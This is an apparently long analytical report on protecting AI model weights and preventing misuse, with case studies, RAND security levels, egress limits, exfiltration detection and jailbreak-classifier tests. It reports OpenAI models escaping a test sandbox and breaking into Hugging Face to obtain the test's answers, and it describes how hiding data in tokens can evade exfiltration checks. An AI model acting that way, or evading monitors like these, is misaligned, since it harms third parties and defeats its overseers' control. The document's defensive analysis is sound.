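### Unauthorised use without copying

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding security flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and limited it to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group had reportedly used information from an earlier leak to guess where to find the model.

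Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article says the group "leaked" the model, but the reports describe people using it, and none says they copied the weights.

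The group reportedly did not use Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Bloomberg's account came from a person familiar with the matter and was backed by screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but not that it had avoided using it for cyberattacks. In early coverage, VKTR wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether it had used the model's offensive capabilities.

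David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. This is a good reason to doubt that approving only a few companies keeps the number of users small. He also concluded that China must already have had access, but that is a guess, since a chat group getting in with a contractor's help is little evidence of what a foreign government has done.

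If the reports are right, Anthropic met both goals, because nobody unauthorised obtained a copy of the weights and nobody caused serious harm. But the plan for releasing Mythos Preview depended on Anthropic choosing who could use it, and people it had not chosen were using it. A developer that checks only for stolen weights and harmful outcomes can miss this third category, unauthorised use without copying.

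Traditional information security would catch this case more easily than the attack on the water utility, because the group had bypassed an access restriction.

A developer could reasonably count the Mythos Preview case as a near miss for safe use, because access rules are one of the safeguards against harmful use and the same weakness might have let in someone more dangerous. But if the developer judges safe use by the harm it finds, it will record nothing until someone gets in and causes harm. It would do better to track unauthorised use separately.

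Unauthorised use is probably common. Uren describes a market in which professors, students and hobbyists in China buy access to Claude from resellers, often for 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Most of them presumably want help with ordinary work. Other unauthorised users are more dangerous. Anthropic's September report includes criminals who spent about three weeks attacking organisations using an API key stolen from another victim. When unauthorised use causes serious harm, it is also a failure to prevent harmful use.

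### Harm without a thief or a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped the isolated test environment, searched for the test's solutions, and obtained them from Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for much of the activity.

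According to OpenAI's technical report, the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. It described the models' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test.

Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and begun to investigate. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company did not yet know which model was involved, but said it could be either a jailbroken model on a developer's servers or an open-weight model without restrictions.

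A jailbroken model would have meant that some developer had failed to prevent harmful use. With an open-weight model, no developer could have cut off the attacker's access. Both possibilities depended on someone wanting to break into Hugging Face, and it turned out that no one did. A victim can see the damage but may not be able to tell which goal the incident belongs to until it learns who was running the model and why.

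The contents of a request can be just as ambiguous. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own servers.

No outsider took OpenAI's weights, and nobody asked the models to attack Hugging Face. The definition of safe use doesn't quite cover this case, because no person was using the models to cause harm. But OpenAI still held the models and could monitor and stop them, just as a developer needs to monitor and stop a dangerous customer. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

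It therefore makes sense for safe use to cover harm that a model causes without anyone intending it. A developer would then have to monitor its own tests as well as its customers. Weight confidentiality may also need to cover copying by the model itself. If the models had copied their weights to an outside server, OpenAI would have lost control of a copy even though no person had stolen it.

The table applies the four questions to each case.

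| Case | What the attacker holds | Authorised access? | Can the developer see and stop the use? | Malicious person? | Goal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy Larkfield's weights | A copy | No | No | Yes | Weight confidentiality |
| A Larkfield customer attacks a water utility | Outputs | Yes | Yes, but it can't recall the replies | Yes | Safe use |
| Researchers extract part of OpenAI's models | One layer of weights | Yes | The queries, but not use of the extracted layer | No | Weight confidentiality |
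| Labs distil Claude | An imitation | No, mostly fraudulent accounts | The queries, but not use of the imitation | Competitors, reportedly using fraud | Weight confidentiality, if the imitation can replace the original |
| Outsiders use Mythos Preview | Outputs | No | Yes, once it knows | Reportedly no harmful intent | Neither goal directly; access control failed |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No human attacker | The test, but not the break-in | Yes, but OpenAI noticed late | No | Safe use, if it includes harm nobody intended |

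## What it takes to keep the weights from being copied

To keep its weights confidential, a developer has to know where every copy is, who can access it, and how data can leave the machine that holds it. RAND's benchmarks group the security measures by type, but a developer could take them in the order below. Finding the copies has to come early, because a developer has to know which servers hold the weights before it can restrict the data leaving them.

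| Task | When it enters RAND's levels | Main cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attacker to stop | Before anything else, since it decides the level | Each level costs much more than the one below |
| Find and reduce the copies | SL2, and more strictly at SL3 | Researchers can't copy the model to a spare server |
| Cut the number of people with access | Relevant staff only from SL1; suggested caps at SL3 | More waiting for approval |
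| Replace direct reading with narrow interfaces | SL3; special hardware at SL4 | Many popular research tools no longer work |
| Limit outgoing data | SL3 for some interfaces; SL4 for all connections | Less capacity for researchers and customers |
| Protect the weights in use | SL4 | Engineers find faults harder to diagnose |
| Secure buildings and suppliers | Basic measures at SL1; much stricter ones from SL3 | Ordinary cloud services and software may not qualify |
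| Test by attempted exfiltration | Outside testers at SL2; dedicated exfiltration attempts at SL4 | Skilled testers are expensive, and fixes take time |

### Choosing the attacker to stop

Larkfield lost its weights once to an engineer and once to a criminal group, so it needs SL3, the level meant to stop insiders and cybercrime syndicates. If it also feared a foreign intelligence agency, it would need SL4 or SL5. RAND recommends that a developer at SL3 have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its staff, whichever is larger. At SL4, it recommends a team of about 100 that can veto product decisions that might weaken security.

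Developers can easily underestimate a state's ability to steal weights. A security team might estimate that an attack costs $500,000 because the software flaw it relies on sells for that much, but a state agency that already knows of the flaw can reuse it for very little. Heavy spending on one defence also doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a better firewall won't stop a bribed employee from copying the weights.

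RAND generally advises developers to complete one security level before paying for the next. The exception is work that takes years, such as building a data centre or persuading a chipmaker to change its designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on this kind of work. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can reach them

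At SL2, weights may exist only on servers, never on laptops. Researchers can still copy them from one server to another, so the developer must either prevent copies that lack proper protection or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few central places, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work, and researchers can't make their own copies. Setting up an authorised copy, for example in a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. In May 2025, some developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, Thiergart's (2025) talk on protecting data centres and weights.

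RAND also suggests how many people should have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights if output is limited, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Permissions expire and must be renewed. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

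The reason to cap the number of people with access to the weights is that a spy can bribe, threaten or deceive any of them. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to admit whom they work for. A recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as someone trying to slow AI down to an employee who thinks it is moving too fast. A recruiter can also persuade an employee to copy one apparently harmless file, then threaten to report them for it unless they keep cooperating.

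RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. At SL3, RAND recommends teaching staff what to report, checking the background of every employee, and screening those with access to the weights every six months. At SL4, it recommends a programme like the one the United States uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.

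Ordinary background checks probably aren't enough against a state. According to *AI Security Priorities*, they typically cover only criminal records and past employment, so they would miss debts or contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The paper cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs under stolen identities. It proposes adapting government vetting for AI companies. Thiergart considers the existing US clearance process too slow for an industry that employs many foreign citizens, and thinks dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

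### Letting people use the weights without reading them

For SL3, RAND describes three methods that let staff use the weights but make the weights hard to copy. A developer can use different methods for different jobs.

The most restrictive form of access to the weights is through a set of services that the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and receive tokens. Researchers who fine-tune the model get one service that runs inputs forward through it and another that passes error signals back. Such services are harder to design than they look. Even a function that returns only one weight per request can expose the whole model, because an engineer can write a script that calls it a trillion times.

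Researchers who need more freedom can run any code in a secure environment that limits how much output they can take away. Those who need unlimited output can work on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This arrangement is the most flexible, but it is expensive and hard to scale, and its security depends on searches at the door finding any hidden devices.

All three arrangements make research less convenient. Researchers would have to replace or adapt many popular programs for debugging a model or studying its inner workings, because those programs read the weights directly. At SL4, every connection between the weights and the outside world also has to pass through simple, specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs, so an attacker who finds a software flaw elsewhere has fewer ways to get the weights out.

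### Limiting how much data can leave

A limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, works regardless of how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

Suppose Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters and stores each as one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it using the whole connection, and how many customers the same connection could serve if each received 100 tokens a second, of 4 bytes each.

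| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Customers served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2 hours | About 31,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | About 310 |
| RAND's example for SL4: 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years | About 4 |

The table includes a 100-gigabyte column because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would halve the size of Larkfield's file. Some models also use only part of their weights for any one token, so even a quarter of the file might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) adds that thieves can compress what they steal, which is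 another reason for such a margin.

Now suppose 100,000 customers are receiving answers at once. Larkfield needs 320 megabits per second for their text alone, or about 3.5 terabytes a day, which is more than three times the size of the model. A company-wide limit high enough for this traffic would let a thief who took over the connection copy the weights in about seven hours.

RAND's experts heatedly debated these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use.

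The figures suggest that both sides could be right about different systems. Limits suit a research environment well. RAND's example gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a hard cap of, say, 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take Larkfield's whole file. All 50 together would need 20 months, or two months if 100 gigabytes were enough. (RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights a year, which for Larkfield is 10 gigabytes. Fifty full quotas come to 600, so a developer shouldn't adopt both examples without doing its own sums.)

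For a public service, a single limit on the whole company's outgoing data does much less, but a developer can limit each server separately. A server that answers 50 customers at once sends out 160 kilobits per second, and at that rate a thief would need 19 months to copy the terabyte. A thief who controlled a hundred such servers could copy a different part of the file from each and finish in six days. Limits on each server therefore help most when the developer can also stop an intruder from moving between servers.

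The developer can also reduce how much data it needs to send customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text generally compresses much better than weights, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests a more radical design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer.

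Developers can also check that outgoing data really consists of answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start sending data on its own. A thief could still pose as a customer and receive pieces of the weights disguised as replies. To catch this, the developer can rerun requests and check whether the model would have given those replies.

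*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a way to run this check after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. A model picks its tokens partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes the random choices. Across four models, the method quickly caught simulated attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed escaped detection for 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

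At 0.03 bits per token, copying Larkfield's weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, which is ten months of its traffic at 100,000 customers, compared with seven hours before. But copying a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, so the check can't protect small secrets this way.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on a physical limit on how much data can leave the protected area, which holds even if nobody detects the attack. It assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption fits its main use case, a company that uses its best model mostly for its own research. Such a company can save capacity by removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave the protected area. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make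 it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### Protecting the weights while the model runs

RAND recommends encrypting stored weights at SL1 and above, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the sealed part receives any sensitive data, it can prove to another computer which program it is running.

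RAND adds confidential computing at SL4, "when available". The key that decrypts the weights must never leave a sealed area of the hardware, and only audited code may run there. That code may output only the model's answers. The hardware must also withstand physical attack, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips did not. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production.

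By 2026 developers had made some progress toward running models this way for customers. *AI Security Priorities* describes joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, but also reports a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Chips from different makers still lacked a common way to prove that they were secure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial products still weren't designed to stop physical attacks. The sealed area also makes faults harder to investigate and can interfere with monitoring.

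A secure weight module would go further. This proposed device, like the one RAND described for SL5, would keep the weights in a tamper-resistant case and have no operating system for an attacker to exploit. *AI Security Priorities* breaks the work into separate projects, including a chip that can only run models and a case that can withstand attacks by a state. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for the case alone and predicts that the complete module is several years from production. A module that slowed the model by less than 10 per cent would probably be practical. Customers could still use the model's answers for distillation, which *AI Security Priorities* treats as an unsolved problem.

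### Buildings and suppliers

Thieves can also try to copy the weights by getting into the building. At SL3, RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers, with searches for intruders about every hour and for hidden devices about every month. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the weights, and engineers remove parts that could carry data out, such as speakers and Wi-Fi antennas. At SL5, armed guards protect the site and nobody works on the system alone.

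These rules limit where a developer can keep its model. Larkfield could reach SL2 in an ordinary cloud provider's data centre. At SL3 it would need machines not shared with other customers, and at SL4 it would need at least a separate room. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4.

A supplier can unintentionally let a thief in. From SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer, including the company that maintains the air conditioning. At SL4, the developer also approves every program that runs on a machine with access. RAND expected popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code, so the developer would have to secure them or build its own. This may be the least convenient measure for engineers, who would have to give up tools that the rest of the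 field shares.

### Trying to steal the weights

A developer can test these measures by paying people to try to defeat them. At SL2, an outside company tests the system before anyone calls it secure. At SL3, a highly skilled team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login details so that it can act as a dishonest insider. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer as if all the others had already failed, and one broken layer counts as a failure of the whole system.

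SL4 adds direct tests for exfiltration. The developer puts a program next to the weights that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it makes contact, the weights are not properly isolated. A human team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for any way to get data out. Starting there makes the test quicker and reflects the assumption that an attacker will eventually reach that server.

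Tests are less convincing as evidence that weights are safe from the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities* reports that no commercial team can fully simulate a top state operation. Companies also often give testers too little money, forbid some kinds of attack, or fail to fix what the testers find. The paper suggests compensating for a team's weaknesses by giving it some of what a state might have, such as access to the network or the building. It also suggests fixing urgent flaws within two weeks and other serious ones within four, then testing again. A claim that weights are secure means little unless we know what the testers could do and whether the company fixed the problems they found.

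### Where developers stand

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 listed ten controls on the company's model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, a second employee's approval for access, physical security keys for logging in, and a rule that staff with special cloud privileges log in again every hour. The controls were meant to protect models under ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a set of deployment and security protections, from most attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic said it would need to invest more to stop states with advanced capabilities, such as the ability to exploit previously unknown software flaws.

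Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders". The version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates this exclusion to 14 May 2025, when the company amended a footnote and called the change minor. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defines these insiders by their access rather than their skill. They are people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This would include Larkfield's engineer, who was allowed to load the weights and took them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 on this point. Anthropic doesn't promise that its controls will stop such a person, but they may, because a second employee has to approve access and a limit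 on outgoing data applies to all staff.

Outsiders know less about other developers. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal judgement, and Thiergart acknowledged that no developer states its level publicly. As a leader of the SL5 task force, Thiergart works with these companies and probably knows more than most outsiders, but also has a reason to stress how much remains to be done.

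In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach and expected that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The task force published the first draft of its standard in March 2026, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, while *AI Security Priorities* refers to a timeline of more than five years. The longer estimate seems more plausible for the full set of protections, because the chips don't yet meet the standard's requirements and the secure weight module doesn't exist. A company could build an isolated data centre sooner and use it only for internal research. Thiergart has asked whether a developer could run models for customers at SL5 at all.

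### Why a theft may go unnoticed

Success means that no unauthorised person has a copy of the weights, but a developer can't observe this directly, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

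The *International AI Safety Report* cites no confirmed, publicly documented model theft. This is fairly good evidence that criminals weren't regularly stealing frontier models and selling them, because buyers would probably have talked. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence agencies weren't stealing them, because an agency would have strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret.

The leaks that RAND counted involved Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta was giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into their servers. This may be why the safety report didn't count the leaks as thefts. Meta and Mistral could have prevented the leaks by following RAND's SL4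 rule against third parties having the weights, but then they couldn't have shared their models this way.

The absence of known thefts proves little, so a developer needs measurements that don't depend on catching a thief. It can count the copies of its weights and the people who can reach them. It can calculate how long a theft would take at the highest rate its connections allow, and record how many test thefts its staff detected. It can also leave fake weights where only an intruder would look, as Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to do. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. All of these measures help a developer judge how hard a theft would be, but it usually can't know more than that.

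Larkfield could do well on all these measurements without making the water utility any safer. If the customer's forty replies averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled about 320 kilobytes. One of RAND's examples of a strict limit for researchers is 400 kilobytes an hour, so all forty replies could have been sent within an hour under that limit.

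## What it takes to prevent harmful use of a model the developer still holds

To stop someone like the Larkfield customer who attacked the water utility, a developer has to work out what people are doing with its model, and every known method can fail to detect some misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to arrange its safeguards in layers, so that each might catch misuse the previous one missed. The table lists the work in roughly the order a developer would do it.

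| Layer | What it adds to the others | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| List of uses to stop | Tells the people building the other layers what to look for | Harms nobody thought of |
| Trained refusals | Work on every route to the model, even with other safeguards off | Jailbreaks, and requests that look harmless |
| Classifiers | Stop many jailbreaks before the answer reaches the user | Projects split into ordinary-looking requests |
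| Exemptions for vetted users | Take account of who is asking and why | A vetted user who lies or loses a password |
| Review of past traffic | Finds patterns across days and accounts | Harm done before anyone looks |
| Closing accounts | Stops a known offender from trying again | The same person under another name |
| Threat intelligence | Finds jailbreaks that people trade elsewhere | Groups that keep their methods to themselves |
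| Fast repair | Stops others from reusing a known jailbreak | Jailbreaks the developer hasn't found |

### Deciding which uses to stop

Anthropic has published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on one of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5, should block. It sorts requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited uses** include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. They help attackers far more than defenders, so the classifiers should block all of them.
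- **High-risk dual uses** include developing exploits and testing the security of industrial control systems. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning publicly accessible systems. They mostly help defenders, and Anthropic expects to allow many of them, though it still blocks a large fraction.
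- **Benign uses** include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. The classifiers should let these through.

The attack on the water utility is a prohibited use, while an engineer testing the same utility's pump controls with its permission would be doing high-risk dual-use work. The attacker and the engineer might send Larkfield identical requests. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful work in this class differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, neither of which is reliably clear from the text of a request.

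A list like this also goes out of date. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can already find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. The range of flaws it is meant to find therefore changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### Refusals and classifiers

Once a developer has a list of harmful uses, it can train the model to refuse them. Refusals don't require running a separate system, and they still work if someone has switched off every other safeguard. Their weakness is that the model has to judge a conversation written largely by the person trying to mislead it.

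A classifier only has to recognise forbidden content. In Anthropic's 2024 design, one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The second updates its score with each new token, so it can cut off a dangerous answer partway through.

The developer also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic set the Fable 5 classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". It made the margin wider than on earlier models. A wider margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

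### How classifiers have done in tests

The best-known tests are those Anthropic ran on its own model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from written rules about which content to allow and forbid, mainly concerning chemical and biological weapons. They used a language model to turn the rules into thousands of example conversations and trained classifiers on them. They then sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had only its trained refusals, 86 per cent of the prompts succeeded, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4 per cent.

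The team also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. Over about two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an updated version, and at least one person succeeded.

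*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a design that uses less compute by running a quick check on all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

| Test | Effort | Attacks | Harmless requests refused | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use | Too high for practical use |
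| Improved version, 2025 | 10,000 machine-written prompts | 4.4% succeeded, down from 86% | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 23.7% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people got answers to all eight questions | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
| New design, 2026 | About 1,700 hours | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

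The clearest improvement is the drop in extra computing. A developer might hesitate to use almost a quarter more computing for every answer, but 1 per cent more is easy to justify. The lower refusal rate also matters, because a safeguard that annoys customers gives the developer a reason to weaken it.

The attack results are harder to compare because each test used different attackers and a different measure of success. The 3,000-hour result came from the prototype that was too strict to use, so it can't be combined with the later version's low refusal rate. Blockchain News, relaying Anthropic's posts from January 2026, reports that the earlier system remained vulnerable to two types of attack.

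A 4.4 per cent success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 36 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a developer should watch for users who repeatedly try and fail, and close their accounts.

Outside testers can find jailbreaks that a company's own tests miss. Anthropic gave government testers from the United States and Britain direct access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came and refine the next. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Britain's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's testing. If so, a developer that counts only its own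 testers' hours will probably overestimate how strong its classifiers are.

### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose Larkfield handles 10 million conversations a week, 10 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, a rate between the two refusal figures in the table.

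The classifier will flag nine or ten malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones (0.1 per cent of 9,999,990), so only about one flag in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, reading them all takes 833 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Because almost every flag is false, the reviewers might well start dismissing flags without reading the conversations properly.

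A more sensitive classifier would hardly help. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 per cent would catch, on average, one more malicious conversation every two weeks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would give reviewers 9,000 fewer conversations to check each week.

Larkfield could avoid the review by having the classifier block every flagged conversation automatically. This would interrupt 10,000 harmless conversations a week, which may be acceptable if the alternative is helping someone build a biological weapon. But Larkfield couldn't reasonably close 10,000 accounts or report their owners to the police on the same evidence, because more severe responses require more certainty.

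A second check can shorten the list before people read it. Anthropic described a system in which a small, cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI agents cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. The same reduction would leave Larkfield with 54 false alarms a week, which one person could read in a morning. However, Mowshowitz adds that in two cases the second stage also discarded most of the true detections, so Larkfield might miss more than half of the attacks its first classifier had found.

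Looking at accounts instead of single conversations works better in some cases. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 accounts, with 100 conversations each, and all ten malicious conversations come from one account. If false alarms happen at random, only about 15 harmless accounts will collect three or more flags in the week, and the malicious account almost certainly will too. Reviewers would then examine about 16 accounts instead of 10,000 conversations.

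But false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A virologist or a professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) will repeatedly set off the classifiers with legitimate work, and accounts like theirs would fill the reviewers' list.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A developer can check who some of these people are and exempt them from certain classifiers. In 2025, Anthropic said it vetted such users manually, looking at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected their own information. Its earlier plan also included checking whether the intended use was beneficial.

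The last of the 2025 checks, on information security, is easy to overlook. An exempt account is valuable to an attacker because its owner has already passed the checks. A trustworthy laboratory that is careless with its passwords could give a criminal the same access as a dishonest one could.

Vetting takes time and favours large institutions. An independent security researcher may have no organisation for a developer to examine. If Larkfield exempts only established companies from its restrictions, some capable defenders will lose access to its best tools, while attackers will look for ways around the restrictions.

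### Reviewing traffic and closing accounts

A classifier that reads one request at a time could work perfectly and still miss all forty requests behind the attack on the water utility. A reviewer who reads them together might notice that someone with no apparent connection to a utility was assembling software to control its pumps.

Review after the fact can also use slower and more expensive methods, because no customer is waiting for the result. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts and keys against the customers they belonged to. It caught several of these attackers only by examining many requests over time. This requires storing conversations, which some customers object to on privacy grounds.

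Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a criminal who went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reached the flagged conversation the next morning could close the account and warn the victim, but the criminal would already have had a night to copy the data. Because review can come too late, classifiers that act immediately are still useful for the most dangerous requests, despite their false alarms.

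### What detected misuse looks like

The September report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used Claude at every stage of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People set the targets and adjusted the instructions, but much of the rest ran automatically.

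In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. The affiliates also used an API key stolen from a victim, so checking who had opened the account would have led to an honest company.

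The third case is much less clear. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to change how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. People planning a terrorist attack don't usually apply for scientific funding, so the applicant may have been a real scientist. But the research could have been dangerous whatever the applicant intended.

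These cases are good evidence of what some attackers can do with a commercial model, but they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which it calls atypical. It also can't count misuse that it failed to detect or that involved other companies' models or open-weight models run on people's own machines. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

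Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may explain why it found so little misuse, but these models were also newer and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so fewer people had the chance to misuse them. Attackers skilled enough to use the strongest models may also be better at avoiding detection.

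An operation described as "disrupted" may already have caused harm. Anthropic stopped the Russian group from using Claude only after the group had stolen the records. A developer would measure safe use better by recording how much harm happened before it acted than by counting the accounts it closed.

### Learning of failures and repairing them

Developers also look for evidence of jailbreaks outside their own systems. Anthropic pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them, and rewards researchers who report universal jailbreaks. This can reveal a weakness before it appears often enough in the developer's own traffic for anyone to notice. It is unlikely to reveal much about a state agency, which has no reason to publicize the jailbreaks it uses.

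Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to act. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it hopes other developers and governments will adopt. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things:

1. how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
2. how many kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
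4. how easily attackers could find it

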